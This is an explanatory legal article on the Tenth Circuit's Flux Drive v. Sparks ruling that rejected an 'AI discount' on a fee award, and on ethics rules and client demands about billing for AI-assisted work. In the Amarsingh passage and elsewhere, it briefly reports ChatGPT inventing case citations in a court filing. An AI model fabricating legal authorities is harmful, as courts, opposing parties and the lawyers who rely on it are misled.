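# Flux Drive v. Sparks and whether a law firm's use of AI lowers the fees its opponent must pay

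## The lawsuit and why Flux Drive had to pay its opponents' lawyers

*Flux Drive v. Sparks* is an American trade secrets case that dealt in part with whether a law firm's use of AI lowers the fees its opponent must pay. On October 30, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld orders requiring Flux Drive, a maker of equipment for industrial motors, and its four co-plaintiffs to pay the legal fees of three defendants who had left the case early. Flux Drive had challenged the orders on several grounds. One, according to *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026), was that the defendants' lawyers had used AI and online research tools and so should have cost less. The court rejected this argument for lack of evidence.

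Press accounts have left some confusion about the basic facts. The Tenth Circuit's page for *Flux Drive, et al. v. Sparks, et al* lists the filing date as Friday, October 30, and Reuters covered the ruling on November 2. *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article that relays the Reuters story, appeared on Saturday, November 7 and places the ruling "on Friday", which a reader would naturally take to mean November 6. Its summary line also calls the losing side "the client", but Flux Drive was the opponent of the firm in question, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, and never its client. Flux Drive had to pay the firm's bill because of a Colorado law that departs from the usual American practice. Michael Sparks, the engineer at the centre of the alleged theft, took no part in the appeal, although the case bears his name.

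### What Flux Drive alleged, and what the three defendants answered

Flux Drive makes magnetic couplings that sit between a motor and the machine it turns. In a brochure, Flux Drive (2014) describes one such device, an "adjustable speed drive", as two separately rotating halves with an air gap of 0.070 inches between them. One half has magnets and the other has an induction rotor. When one half starts to turn relative to the other, a current develops in the rotor, and the resulting magnetic pull builds until the machine turns too. The company advertises a cushioned start, variable speed and lower energy use.

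The plaintiffs were two Flux Drive companies, Impact Engineering, Tri-Tec Manufacturing, and Philip Corbin III, who runs Flux Drive Inc. and Impact. In 2024 they sued Sparks, a senior design engineer for Flux Drive Inc. and Tri-Tec, in the federal district court in Colorado, where he lives. They also sued his company CMONSense Design, Lijuan Zhao, and three defendants from Illinois: John Qiang Rong, his wife Leigh Wang, and their partnership Zyrcon Global Strategies. The fees went to these last three, whom Judge Carolyn McHugh calls the Rong defendants in her opinion for the appeals court.

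No court has held a trial in this dispute. McHugh (2026), in *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong*, takes the facts from the complaint and both sides' sworn statements, and some of the background appears undisputed. PRD Technologies, a Chinese company, had an agreement with a New York company, Magnetic Drive Development and Venture, to develop a large water-cooled adjustable speed drive for sale in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Flux Drive Inc. was to design it. Rong, an engineer, was the technical liaison between PRD and the New York company, and in 2018 he attended meetings at the plaintiffs' offices in Washington state.

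The accounts differ from this point. According to the plaintiffs, Rong spent several months learning which of their employees had access to trade secrets. They say he approached Sparks around January 2020 to get those secrets, then passed along a "Master Services Agreement" under which Sparks supplied them through Rong to PRD, which they allege makes unauthorized knockoffs. They also allege that Rong, Wang and Zyrcon helped the scheme by sending more than $20,000 in "bridge financing" to Sparks's bank accounts in Colorado.

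Rong admits that he met Sparks three times at the Washington offices, always in a group, and exchanged emails with him in 2020. He swears that he wrote only to translate and to help Sparks and PRD communicate, as a favor to a friend at PRD named Lincoln Li. He denies that he worked for PRD, took money from it, or had authority to negotiate the agreement, and he says he did not know whether Sparks and PRD meant to hide their dealings.

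Both sides agree that Sparks received the money, but they dispute its purpose. Wang's affidavit gives a larger figure than the complaint. It describes a $23,000 loan in March 2020, with $13,000 from the couple's personal account and $10,000 from Zyrcon's. She says the loan covered Sparks while he waited for a late wire transfer from PRD, and that he repaid all of it in less than a month. The plaintiffs filed a bank statement from Sparks that shows the transfer. A short loan to cover a late payment is consistent with either an innocent favor or an effort to keep a source happy until his buyer paid him.

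The plaintiffs responded to these affidavits with one from Corbin, the emails, the bank statement, and testimony by Sparks and by an employee of James Pi of the New York company. McHugh found that most of this did not meaningfully contradict the Rong defendants. The exception was Sparks's testimony that he had sent the Master Services Agreement to Rong because Rong was "a person that [he] would supposedly report to." The plaintiffs argued that this conflicted with Rong's claim to have been only a go-between.

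### Why the Colorado court let the three go

The plaintiffs brought six claims against the Rong defendants: fraudulent concealment, misappropriation of trade secrets under a Colorado act, the same under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, civil conspiracy, unjust enrichment, and conversion (treating someone else's property as one's own). Soon after the suit began, before contesting the claims on the merits, the Rong defendants moved to dismiss it for lack of personal jurisdiction under Rule 12(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

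Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant, rather than over a type of case. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated suit, a Colorado court can require someone from another state to appear only if that person has sufficient contacts with Colorado. Courts in a person's home state always have personal jurisdiction over them. Elsewhere, the plaintiff must normally show that the defendant deliberately directed activity at the state and that the plaintiff's injury arises out of that activity. The court then considers whether it would be fair to make the defendant appear.

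Rong and Wang swore that they lived in Illinois, that Zyrcon was an Illinois partnership, and that none of the three had ever been present, owned property, kept accounts or done business in Colorado. A judge ruling on such a motion accepts the complaint's allegations as true only where the defendant's affidavits do not contradict them. If the two sides' affidavits conflict, the judge resolves the conflict in the plaintiff's favor. But the judge disregards an allegation that the defendant denies under oath and the plaintiff does not support with evidence. This rule hurt the plaintiffs because little of their material contradicted Rong and Wang.

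A magistrate judge, who handles preliminary matters for the district judge, recommended dismissal, and the district judge agreed. According to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit* (2026), the plaintiffs had failed to show that their injuries arose from any contact there may have been with Colorado, and the appeals court affirmed on the same ground. The meetings took place in Washington state, the Rong defendants lived in Illinois, and the alleged buyer was in China. The Rong defendants were connected to Colorado through Sparks, who lived, read his email and banked there. The plaintiffs could point to a loan that reached a Colorado account, but they had to connect it to their injury, which was the loss of trade secrets.

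The dismissal did not decide whether anyone stole anything. In another case, Judge Nina Y. Wang of the Colorado federal court quoted the Supreme Court's rule that a court without personal jurisdiction is "powerless to proceed to an adjudication." The judge in Flux Drive's case therefore could neither clear the Rong defendants nor find against them. After such a dismissal, a plaintiff can ordinarily sue again in a court that has jurisdiction over the defendant. For these three defendants, the most obvious choice would be a court in Illinois. The fee award therefore does not mean the court found that the accusations were false or that Flux Drive made them in bad faith.

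### How a losing party comes to owe the other side's fees

In most countries the loser of a lawsuit pays at least part of the winner's legal costs. In the United States, under the "American rule", each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Rodriguez, in *CLVM LLC v. Van Handel*, an order of the same Colorado federal court, treats this rule as the basic starting point for any request for fees. Exceptions come mainly from contracts and statutes. Making one side pay the other's legal bill is called fee shifting, and Colorado has an unusually strict fee-shifting rule.

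McHugh describes it as a statute that requires a fee award when a court dismisses an action for lack of personal jurisdiction. The provision that fits this description is section 13-17-201 of the Colorado Revised Statutes. It applies to suits over injuries from a tort, a civil wrong such as fraud or conversion. If a court dismisses such a suit before trial, on the defendant's motion, for one of the reasons in Rule 12(b), the defendant is entitled to reasonable attorney fees for defending it. Those reasons include lack of personal jurisdiction and failure to state a valid legal claim.

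The word "mandates" means that the judge must award fees once the conditions are met, even if the plaintiff sued honestly in the wrong state. Many other fee statutes let a judge weigh whether an award would be just, or require some misconduct by the loser. The amount is still open to dispute, because the statute gives the defendant only *reasonable* fees. Flux Drive's complaints about routine tasks and about AI concern that amount.

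One of the suit's six claims arose under federal law, which makes the use of a state fee statute less obvious. The federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, has its own narrower fee provision, which lets a winning defendant recover fees if the plaintiff brought the claim in bad faith. The other five claims rested on Colorado law, and several of them, such as fraudulent concealment and conversion, are ordinary torts. The district court applied the Colorado statute and awarded the full amount the Rong defendants had requested, with no deduction for the federal claim, and the appeals court affirmed. The work would have been hard to divide anyway, since a motion arguing that a defendant is not subject to jurisdiction in Colorado takes about as much effort for six claims as for five.

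Federal judges in Colorado regularly handle such requests. In July 2025, Starnella (2025) considered a motion under the same statute in *Goode v. Gaia, Inc*, filed by three individuals who had been defendants in a suit against the media company Gaia. Her recommendation first addresses the right to fees, then separately covers the billing rates and hours.

### The lodestar

To put a figure on "reasonable", American courts usually begin with a sum they call the lodestar:

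lodestar = hours reasonably worked × reasonable hourly rate

When several lawyers worked on a case, the court does this calculation for each and adds the results. In a hypothetical case, a partner spends 20 hours on a motion to dismiss at $700 an hour, and an associate spends 60 hours at $400. The partner's time is worth $14,000 and the associate's $24,000, so the lodestar is $38,000. If the judge decides that 10 of the associate's hours repeated the partner's work, the judge removes them, which reduces the associate's share to $20,000 and the lodestar to $34,000.

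The rate is easier to establish than the hours because there is a market to compare it with. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Denying Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law Entering Judgment* (2023), from an unrelated case, defines a reasonable rate as the prevailing one in the relevant community for a lawyer of similar experience. Courts therefore compare a Denver lawyer's rate with what similar lawyers in the area charge, whatever the client agreed to pay. The party asking for its fees has to support both the rate and the hours. Once it has, courts presume that the rate multiplied by the hours is a reasonable fee.

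There is no market price for a judge to check hours against, so the judge must use the time records to decide whether the work was needed, took a reasonable amount of time and involved a reasonable number of people. Hours that fail this test don't count, even if the lawyers worked them and the client paid for them. An opponent who raises AI is disputing the number of hours rather than the hourly rate, by arguing that the job should have taken less time with the tools the lawyers had.

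The order of the calculation can decide whether a fee award survives appeal. In *Elk Creek Ranch Owners Association v. Elk Creek Ranch Development, Inc* (2026), a Colorado trial judge calculated the lodestar with unreasonable hours included, then deducted a percentage for excessive, unnecessary or overstaffed work. The Colorado Court of Appeals held that unreasonable hours must be removed before the multiplication and reversed the award, which was $1,261,649.10 according to the Colorado Bar Association's *Elk Creek Ranch Owners Assn v. Elk Creek Ranch Development Inc* case note. In the invented example above, a 10 percent cut at the end would give $34,200, close to the $34,000 that results from striking the duplicated hours, but the percentage would not show which work the judge found unreasonable. A party that objects to a bill does better to challenge particular hours, because a general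 complaint that the total is too high gives a court little to strike out.

### Two awards, three appeals

About two years passed between the complaint and the appeals court's decision. A calendar of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) lists a motion hearing in the case before the magistrate judge on April 23, 2025. After the district judge dismissed the Rong defendants, the plaintiffs appealed, and the appeals court opened the first of its three files that year.

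That appeal came early, because federal appeals courts mostly hear appeals from final decisions, and a ruling that removes some defendants while the suit continues against others is not normally final. The Rong defendants meanwhile asked for their fees, and the district court granted the request in full. In the same order, though neither side had asked it to, the court used Rule 54(b), which allows a judge to enter final judgment for some parties before the whole case is over. The dismissal and the fee award could then both be appealed before the case against Sparks ended. The plaintiffs appealed the fee award as well.

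The Rong defendants then filed a supplemental motion for the fees they had incurred since filing their first request. The district court granted it with a slight modification, and the plaintiffs appealed a third time. The appeals court combined the three appeals and affirmed all three orders.

| District court's order | Fees awarded | Appeal number | Year of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of the Rong defendants | None | 25-1308 | 2025 |
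| First fee award, with final judgment under Rule 54(b) | $114,663 | 26-1013 | 2026 |
| Supplemental fee award | About $68,000 | 26-1292 | 2026 |

News reports give two different totals, which can both be right. Colliander reports that the district court awarded $114,663 after going through the firm's time records, and rounds this to $115,000 at the head of the article. Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight* reports $183,000. The $114,663 fits the first award alone, and the $183,000 fits both awards together. If so, the supplemental award was roughly $68,000. That figure, used in the table, is the difference between the two reported sums, so it is only as exact as Law360's rounding.

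The second award was more than a third of the total, and all of it was for work after the first fee request. According to Justia's summary, the appeals court upheld the district court's authority to add such fees even after it had entered judgment. Continuing to litigate can therefore cost the party that owes fees more, because it may also have to pay for the other side's additional hours.

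## What the appeals court decided about AI and the fees

The Colorado statute required Flux Drive to pay reasonable fees, so to reduce the bill it had to show that some of the hours were unreasonable. According to Colliander, Flux Drive argued that the defense lawyers had billed for purely routine tasks and that their use of AI should have lowered the bill. The appeals court accepted neither argument.

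### The objections and the firm's reply

In fee disputes, the paying party often objects to charges for routine tasks. Courts generally refuse to make a losing party pay lawyers' rates for work a secretary could do. In *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1989), the US Supreme Court remarked that purely clerical tasks should not be billed even at a paralegal's rate, whoever does them. The paying party can usually object using only the time records, by marking the entries for filing, scheduling or copying and asking the judge to strike them.

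The time records are much less help to a party that objects to AI. An entry such as "research on personal jurisdiction, 3.2 hours" shows what the lawyer did and for how long, but not how long the research should take a careful lawyer with an AI tool. The objection depends on that comparison, so the paying party needs evidence from outside the records, such as sworn testimony from another lawyer who does similar work with similar tools.

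Flux Drive also cited online research tools, but lawyers have searched case law electronically since the 1970s, and the hours that judges now consider normal presumably already reflect this. The question about AI, however, was new to the court, according to Lee.

The two sides do not seem to have disputed that Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck used AI. According to Colliander, the defendants replied that the firm's lawyers had checked all AI-assisted research. Colliander does not report how Flux Drive learned of the AI use. It may have learned of it from the fee request, because the Colorado federal court's local rules require a party seeking fees to file a detailed description of the work, which could have included an entry or charge for an AI tool.

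The defendants also replied that Flux Drive could not identify any inflated time entry or unnecessary task. This answered both objections without requiring the defendants to explain how much time AI had saved. Colliander's account contains no figure from either side for the time saved or the time spent on checking.

The district judge granted the first fee request in full, so any AI objection made there had no visible effect on the amount. News coverage does not report what Flux Drive told the district judge about AI. Federal appeals courts ordinarily decline to consider arguments first raised on appeal, but the panel answered this one on its merits. Either Flux Drive had made the argument in the district court, or the panel chose not to reject it for being raised late.

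An appeals court works from the record that the parties made in the district court and hears no new witnesses. If Flux Drive wanted to show that AI should have cut the hours, it had to file its evidence, such as an expert's opinion or a comparison with other firms' bills, while the fee motions were before the district judge. Its lawyer could not add that evidence in an appeal brief.

### How the panel reasoned

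McHugh wrote for a unanimous panel that included Judges Scott Matheson and Richard Federico. She agreed with part of Flux Drive's argument. According to Colliander's summary of the opinion, the court accepted that AI and other digital research tools can reduce the hours a job requires and so lower the fee. This follows from the lodestar formula, as long as lawyers bill only for the time they work.

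McHugh then noted that ethics rules require lawyers to check the cases they cite. Generative AI can cite decisions that do not exist or misdescribe real ones, and a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents no matter what tool drafted it. Some of the time lawyers spend on AI-assisted research is therefore professionally required, and a judge cannot tell how many hours a firm's lawyers should have needed just from knowing that they used AI.

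Less than nine months earlier, the same court had punished a lawyer for neglecting this duty. In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines, Inc.*, Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer representing herself, appealed the dismissal of her racial discrimination and breach of contract claims against the airline. The Tenth Circuit affirmed the dismissal and sanctioned her for misusing generative AI. Colliander reports that her filing contained cases invented by ChatGPT and that she had to pay the other side $1,000. According to the Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2026), this appeared to be the Tenth Circuit's second case involving false AI-generated material, and the Colorado Supreme Court had recently amended its rules of professional conduct to warn lawyers about improper use of AI.

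The court has since tightened its requirements. When Colliander wrote in early November, the court had proposed requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked every citation, quotation and piece of legal analysis in a filing. Henderson (2026) reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that by November 25 the court had put in place a rule requiring human review of all filings that use AI. A court that requires this checking can hardly treat the hours spent on it as unnecessary, although it can still ask whether a lawyer took too long.

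The panel placed the burden of proof on the party claiming that the bill was inflated, and Flux Drive lost because it offered no evidence. In McHugh's formulation, which Colliander gives in Swedish, the plaintiffs had not shown that defense counsel's use of AI made the hours they actually worked unreasonable. Other courts have also faced the question of how this burden fits with the fee applicant's own duty to document its hours, which is a matter of general fee law.

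A fee based on hours *actually worked* already reflects any time that AI saved, which makes the objection harder to win. Suppose a brief would take 30 hours by older methods, but a lawyer using AI spends 12 hours on research and drafting and 6 more on checking, and bills for 18. To get a further reduction, the opponent would have to show that 18 hours was still too many, perhaps because the checking should have taken 2 hours or because a competent user of the tool would have finished the draft in 5. Flux Drive argued only in general terms that the bill should have been lower.

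Colliander's account does not suggest that the panel found that checking had used up whatever time the software saved Brownstein's lawyers. Because Flux Drive offered no evidence, the panel did not need to decide how much time, if any, the defendants' lawyers had saved.

### Why the appeals court gave the district judge the benefit of the doubt

Two of the three appeals in the Flux Drive case concerned the fee orders. Appeals courts review the size of a fee award for abuse of discretion, a lenient standard under which a reasonable decision stands even if the appeals judges might have chosen another figure. The trial judge has followed the case and can better judge whether a motion needed 40 hours or 60. The Supreme Court has also wanted to keep fee disputes short, warning in *Hensley v. Eckerhart* (1983) that a fee request "should not result in a second major litigation."

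Appeals courts do not defer in this way on questions of law. Bloomberg Law's *Court Backs $17.3 Million Attorneys' Fees in Oil Royalties Case* (2026) describes a Tenth Circuit appeal that involved both kinds of question. Lawyers for a class of Oklahoma oil well owners had received 33.3 percent of a $52 million settlement. The appeals court held, as a matter of law, that Oklahoma's fee law set no strict ceiling of 30 percent. It then found no abuse of discretion in the percentage, because the trial judge had considered the lawyers' time sheets and proposed hourly rates.

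Flux Drive's appeal raised two mainly legal questions, whether Colorado's fee statute applied and whether the district court could add a supplemental award after judgment. The AI objection concerned whether the fees were reasonable, and the district judge had the most latitude on that issue. Flux Drive therefore had to persuade the panel that no reasonable judge could have awarded the full amount, and it had no evidence of what the amount should have been.

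The same deferential standard could help a paying party in another case. If Flux Drive had filed a credible expert statement and the district judge had taken 10 percent off the research hours, the defendants would have had trouble getting the money back on appeal. An appeals court would be more likely to reverse a cut that had no evidence behind it. A week after the Flux Drive ruling, in *Wisne v. NCAA*, a dispute over college athletes' eligibility, the Tenth Circuit reversed an order because the trial judge had accepted a market definition that lacked evidentiary support. The court was reviewing findings of fact, also under a deferential standard.

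### What the ruling binds other courts to do

The Tenth Circuit classes the decision as a "Published Opinion", which makes it binding precedent. Most appeals end in nonbinding decisions. For example, the Tenth Circuit (2026) issued an order on June 22 in a trademark dispute between two school organizations, with its usual footnote that the order "is not binding precedent" outside a few doctrines that mainly concern the same parties or the same case. Others may cite such an order only for its persuasive value. The court also sanctioned Amarsingh in an "order and judgment", its usual label for these nonbinding decisions. The fee ruling therefore has more formal authority on AI than the better-known kind of case about invented citations.

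Federal district courts in Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming must follow a published Tenth Circuit opinion. Later three-judge panels of the Tenth Circuit must follow it too, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. Federal courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

Only the holding, the part of the opinion that the result depended on, has this binding force. The rest is dicta, which later courts may find helpful but can decline to follow. The holding on AI is narrow because, to reject the AI objection, the panel needed to decide only that a party who claims AI made the billed hours unreasonable has to show it, and that Flux Drive had not.

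McHugh's concession that AI can lower fees is a remark in this sense, because Flux Drive would have lost even if she had left it out. Paying parties will probably quote it anyway, since a federal appeals court has now accepted their premise in a published opinion, and a firm within the circuit will find it awkward to reply that its AI tools don't affect its hours. The comment on verification is closer to the decision because it explains why using AI does not by itself prove overbilling, but the court could have reached the same result on the lack of evidence alone.

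Colliander's article, crediting Reuters, opens by saying the court established that Brownstein's use of AI does not justify lowering its fee. That is accurate for Brownstein's hours on the evidence before the panel. It would go too far as a general rule about law firms, and the article later says that the ruling gives firms no free pass. The panel upheld a judge who declined to reduce the fee, so it did not have to decide what proof would support a reduction or how large one could be.

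State law adds another limit because the Rong defendants' right to fees came from a Colorado statute. Federal courts generally treat such rights as part of state law, on which the Colorado Supreme Court has the last word. In *Wankier v. Crown Equipment* (2003), the Tenth Circuit explained that its reading of a state's law binds federal district courts and later panels in the circuit until the state's highest court resolves the issue. Colorado's courts do not have to follow the federal reading. If the Colorado Supreme Court held that a fee applicant under this statute must account for its use of AI, federal judges applying the statute would have to require that too.

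The ruling may therefore carry different weight in different fee disputes. A federal judge in Denver who applies the same Colorado statute has a published decision on the same question. A judge applying a federal fee statute, such as the one for civil rights suits, would be using different law, but the calculation also begins with reasonable hours, and the panel's reasoning about AI carries over easily. A Colorado state judge can consider the opinion as a federal court's view and still reach a different conclusion.

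### Reactions

Christopher Ottele, the Brownstein partner who represented the Rong defendants in the appeal, welcomed the decision. According to Colliander, he told Reuters that AI is a powerful tool that sophisticated firms have to embrace, and that the ruling confirms it does not replace the judgment and analysis lawyers must bring to every filing. That view suits a firm that wants to use AI and keep charging for its lawyers' time. It also goes further than the court's reported reasoning, because Flux Drive lost for lack of evidence and the panel did not have to measure how much judgment went into the work. Steven Miller, Flux Drive's lawyer, had not answered Reuters's questions.

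On his blog, the lawyer Michael Berman linked the ruling to the "verification-value paradox". Yuvaraj (2025) coined the term in *The Verification-Value Paradox* for the idea that lawyers' duty to check AI output often cancels most of the benefit of using it. McHugh also invoked the duty to verify, but she accepted that AI can reduce hours and fees, so the opinion as reported does not adopt Yuvaraj's view.

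Lee, an English barrister, notes that a judge of the Patents Court in London had earlier refused to treat AI as a reason to cut a budget, giving reasons similar to the panel's. He thinks the useful question for anyone preparing or challenging a bill is what the technology did and what work it left to its user.

Some lawyers may be interested in the decision for reasons unrelated to AI. Morrison Foerster's *A Partial Judgment, a Final Fee Award* (2026) discusses a Tenth Circuit ruling on appeals of fee awards connected to a partial final judgment under Rule 54(b). The article is probably about Flux Drive, because the district court used that rule when it granted the first award, but the title does not name the case.

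Flux Drive could ask the panel or the full court to rehear the case. In a civil case between private parties, a petition is ordinarily due within 14 days of judgment. That made the deadline here November 13, though a court can extend it. Colliander's article, published six days before the deadline, mentions no petition. Unless it petitions for rehearing or gets an extension, Flux Drive has until January 28, 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Supreme Court accepts only a small share of such requests and would be unlikely to choose a fee dispute that was decided on missing evidence.

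## The case for lowering fees when a law firm uses AI

The Tenth Circuit panel accepted that AI can cut the hours a legal job needs, and the argument for lower fees starts there. The number of hours considered reasonable has always depended on the tools lawyers have. A judge today would be unlikely to make a losing party pay for two days of searching printed case reports when a database would have found the same decision in minutes. If AI similarly shortens research and drafting, an opponent should have to pay for fewer hours.

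AI is also common enough to affect what counts as normal practice. LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) cites LexisNexis research in which 94 percent of lawyers used AI for legal work. Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026) cites another LexisNexis survey, from February 2026, in which more than half of the lawyers using AI tools were already working faster. LexisNexis sells legal AI and benefits from such findings, and "use" can mean as little as an occasional summary. But a large firm would now struggle to defend its hours by arguing that using AI for legal research is still unusual.

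Hourly billing gives a payer another reason to examine the bill closely. A firm that halves the time on a task also halves its income from it, unless it raises its rate or fills the free hours with other paid work. Thomson Reuters, another seller of legal AI, says in its *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) that firms spend millions of dollars on tools that cut ten hours of work to two, then must either raise their rates steeply or lose revenue.

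### Three complaints behind the "AI discount"

People ask for an AI discount on different grounds. Some allege overbilling, meaning that the firm charged for time nobody worked. Others complain of excess hours, meaning that the lawyers worked the time they billed but a competent user of AI would have finished sooner. And some payers want a share of the savings even when the hours were honest and efficient, because the job now costs the firm less.

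To put a dollar amount on each complaint, suppose a piece of legal research takes 10 hours by hand and 5 hours with AI, including checking, and the lawyer charges $500 an hour. The research costs $5,000 by hand and $2,500 with AI.

In the overbilling case, the lawyer uses AI and finishes in 5 hours but records 10, because the job used to take that long. The bill is $5,000 and should be $2,500. This is objectionable with or without AI, because the lawyer has misreported the time. It can be hard to detect, since an entry for 10 hours of research looks the same whether or not the lawyer worked all 10. The evidence against it would have to come from something like drafts or the AI tool's usage logs.

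Excess hours would arise if the lawyer had the same tool but used it badly, spent 8 hours on the job and billed for them honestly. The bill would be $4,000, and striking the 3 unnecessary hours would cut it by $1,500. Flux Drive's objection is closest to this kind, although Flux Drive never said how many hours were unnecessary.

The same reasoning could apply to a lawyer who ignored AI and worked all 10 hours by hand. It would remove $2,500, but only if the judge found that a competent lawyer would have used AI, which is much easier to dispute. Thomson Reuters reported in January 2026 that more than 80 percent of senior corporate counsel did not require their outside firms to use AI. A judge might hesitate to call working by hand unreasonable when most large clients were still willing to pay for it. That evidence is getting old, however. In March, *Couples counseling at Legalweek 2026* (Engelland,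 2026) reported a law firm partner's view that many clients assume their firms use AI.

Double counting is easiest when a fee is lowered to share the savings from AI. Suppose the lawyer uses AI well, works 5 hours instead of 10, and bills 5 hours at $500, for a total of $2,500. The payer has already received the whole saving, because the other 5 hours were never billed. A further 20 percent "AI discount" brings the bill down to $2,000. The two sides may agree on that price, but the discount lowers the hourly rate to $400 and doesn't correct the hours.

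A claim to share the savings makes more sense when the price does not fall in proportion to the hours. If the firm had agreed to do the research for a fixed $5,000, based on the old 10 hours, it would keep everything AI saved. Splitting the $2,500 saving evenly would bring the fee to $3,750. A rate increase can have a similar effect. At $700 an hour, the 5 hours cost $3,500, so the payer gets $1,500 of the saving and the firm keeps $1,000. At $1,000 an hour, the firm keeps all of it.

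| Complaint | Hours worked | Original bill | Reduction | Bill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overbilling (10 hours billed) | 5 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Excess hours, AI used badly | 8 | $4,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Excess hours, no AI used | 10 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Share of savings, 20 percent off an hourly bill | 5 | $2,500 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Share of savings, even split of a fixed fee | 5 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $3,750 |

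Percentage cuts can also double count when a bill has more than one fault. Suppose a lawyer worked 8 hours, 3 of them unnecessary, and billed 10 hours at $500 each. Removing the 2 false hours and the 3 unnecessary ones leaves 5 hours, or $2,500. If a judge instead removed the 2 false hours and then halved the rest because AI halves research time, the fee would be $2,000 for 4 hours, less than an honest and efficient lawyer would have charged. The one-half is the difference between research by hand and research with AI, but the lawyer had already used AI in those 8 hours.

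Firms can make the opposite mistake in their own favor by raising their rates because of AI while still claiming the hours the work took without it. Thomson Reuters describes a brief that once took 10 hours and now takes 5 or less, and sets out a theory that the firm could charge more per hour because each hour now delivers more. It adds that clients may not agree and that firms are not yet making the argument confidently. If a firm doubled its rate to $1,000 for this reason but asked an opponent to pay for the old 10 hours, the same work would cost $10,000 instead of $5,000. A paying party can fairly insist that a rate justified by AI apply only to the hours the work takes with AI.

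### What the ethics rules allow

The main American guidance on billing for AI work is Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024 by the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest lawyers' organization in the US. ABA opinions are advisory, but each state sets binding rules for lawyers, usually modeled on the ABA's, that require fees to be reasonable.

The committee said that a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time actually spent. In its example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool to draft a pleading can bill those 15 minutes, plus the time it takes to review the draft for accuracy and completeness. Under this rule, the lawyer in the invented example can bill 5 hours, including the checking, not 10.

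The committee also said that lawyers generally may not charge a client for time spent learning an AI tool that they will use regularly for other clients, because lawyers have to keep themselves competent at their own expense. If the client asks for a particular tool that the lawyer doesn't know, the two can agree, preferably in writing and before the work starts, that the client will pay for the time spent learning it.

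What a firm can charge its client for AI software depends on the kind of tool. A firm should normally treat a feature built into its everyday software as overhead, like rent or electricity, and not charge for it separately unless it has told the client otherwise in advance. If an outside company charges for each use, the firm can pass on the actual cost, but it can't add a profit without the client's agreement. A firm that builds its own tool can agree on a charge with the client in advance. Without an agreement, it may recover only the direct cost and a reasonable part of the related overhead.

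These rules protect a firm's own client, but they also help an opponent who must pay the firm's fees. In *Hensley v. Eckerhart*, the Supreme Court endorsed the principle that lawyers cannot charge an opponent for hours they could not properly bill to their own client. Someone in Flux Drive's position can therefore object to time that the lawyers saved but billed anyway, or spent on a course about the software. The committee's opinion gives much less support to an objection that a firm spent too many hours because it did not use AI. The committee thought it conceivable that lawyers would eventually have to use such tools to do some tasks competently, but it did not announce a duty to use them in 2024.

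Flat fees have caused more disagreement. The ABA committee thought it might be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee for a job that AI has made much quicker. William Josten of Thomson Reuters objected in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?* (2025), calling the limits on hourly fees understandable but those on flat fees potentially troubling. A lawyer who charges a flat fee takes the risk that a job will take longer than expected, and in return usually keeps the gain when it takes less time.

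Virginia's Supreme Court has since sided with the lawyers on this point, approving the Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025) on November 24, 2025. The opinion confirms that lawyers who bill by the hour must charge for the time they actually spend. For other kinds of fee, it concludes that charging the same price with AI as without it is not unreasonable in itself. A lawyer may need more skill to direct an AI tool and catch its errors, and the opinion says time should not be the "preeminent or determinative factor" in judging a fee. The lawyer must still adequately explain the basis of the fee to the client, and may have to explain more when AI has greatly reduced the work.

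The Daily Record (2025), a Maryland newspaper for lawyers, noted that the Virginia opinion conflicted with the ABA's view while the opinion was still awaiting the court's approval. In the invented example, both bodies would agree that a lawyer who bills by the hour must charge $2,500. The ABA committee might object to a fixed fee of $5,000 for the same 5 hours, while the Virginia bar would want to know more about the work before objecting. The disagreement matters little in an ordinary fee-shifting dispute, because the lodestar begins with hours regardless of what the client agreed to pay.

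### What clients are asking for

Clients can ask for a better price without waiting for a judge or an ethics committee, and some of the largest have begun to do so. Human Resources Director describes demands by three Wall Street banks that the Financial Times reported in early September 2026. Goldman Sachs asked its law firms to disclose how much time AI was saving them, and expected to share in the benefit. Citigroup started asking firms to bid for work and to explain in their bids how much they were saving with AI. Morgan Stanley said that by the end of the year it would put most of its outside legal work through competitive bidding and alternative arrangements such as fixed fees.

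The banks are making somewhat different demands. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, said that if AI had reduced the hours on a matter, "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction." If rates stayed the same, an honest hourly bill would produce that result without a discount. Goldman's request to share in the savings goes further, at least where the firm already bills fewer hours. Under Morgan Stanley's approach, the bank negotiates at the start of the job, when it can compare several firms' prices without needing to know how many hours each will work.

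Comments from two lawyers add some support for lower fees. An unnamed restructuring partner told 9fin, a financial news service, that the question of AI savings is "in almost every pitch I see." Amitabh Lal Das, general counsel of Hyundai's Indian company, told an audience in August that faster research with AI should mean fewer billed hours. Bar and Bench's *Rationalising legal fees* adds that Das felt he had paid research fees out of proportion to the advice he got.

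Clients have also started to write the demand into their contracts. According to a Thomson Reuters review cited by Colliander (2026) in *Storbankerna kräver AI-rabatt av advokatbyråerna*, explicit "AI discounts" began to appear during 2026 in tenders and in panel reviews, in which companies choose their approved law firms. Some clients want each line of the invoice to show whether the lawyer used AI and what it saved. Colliander also reports that several large American legal departments now use software to flag time entries that don't fit the automation a firm claims to use. These checks mainly target overbilling and excess hours.

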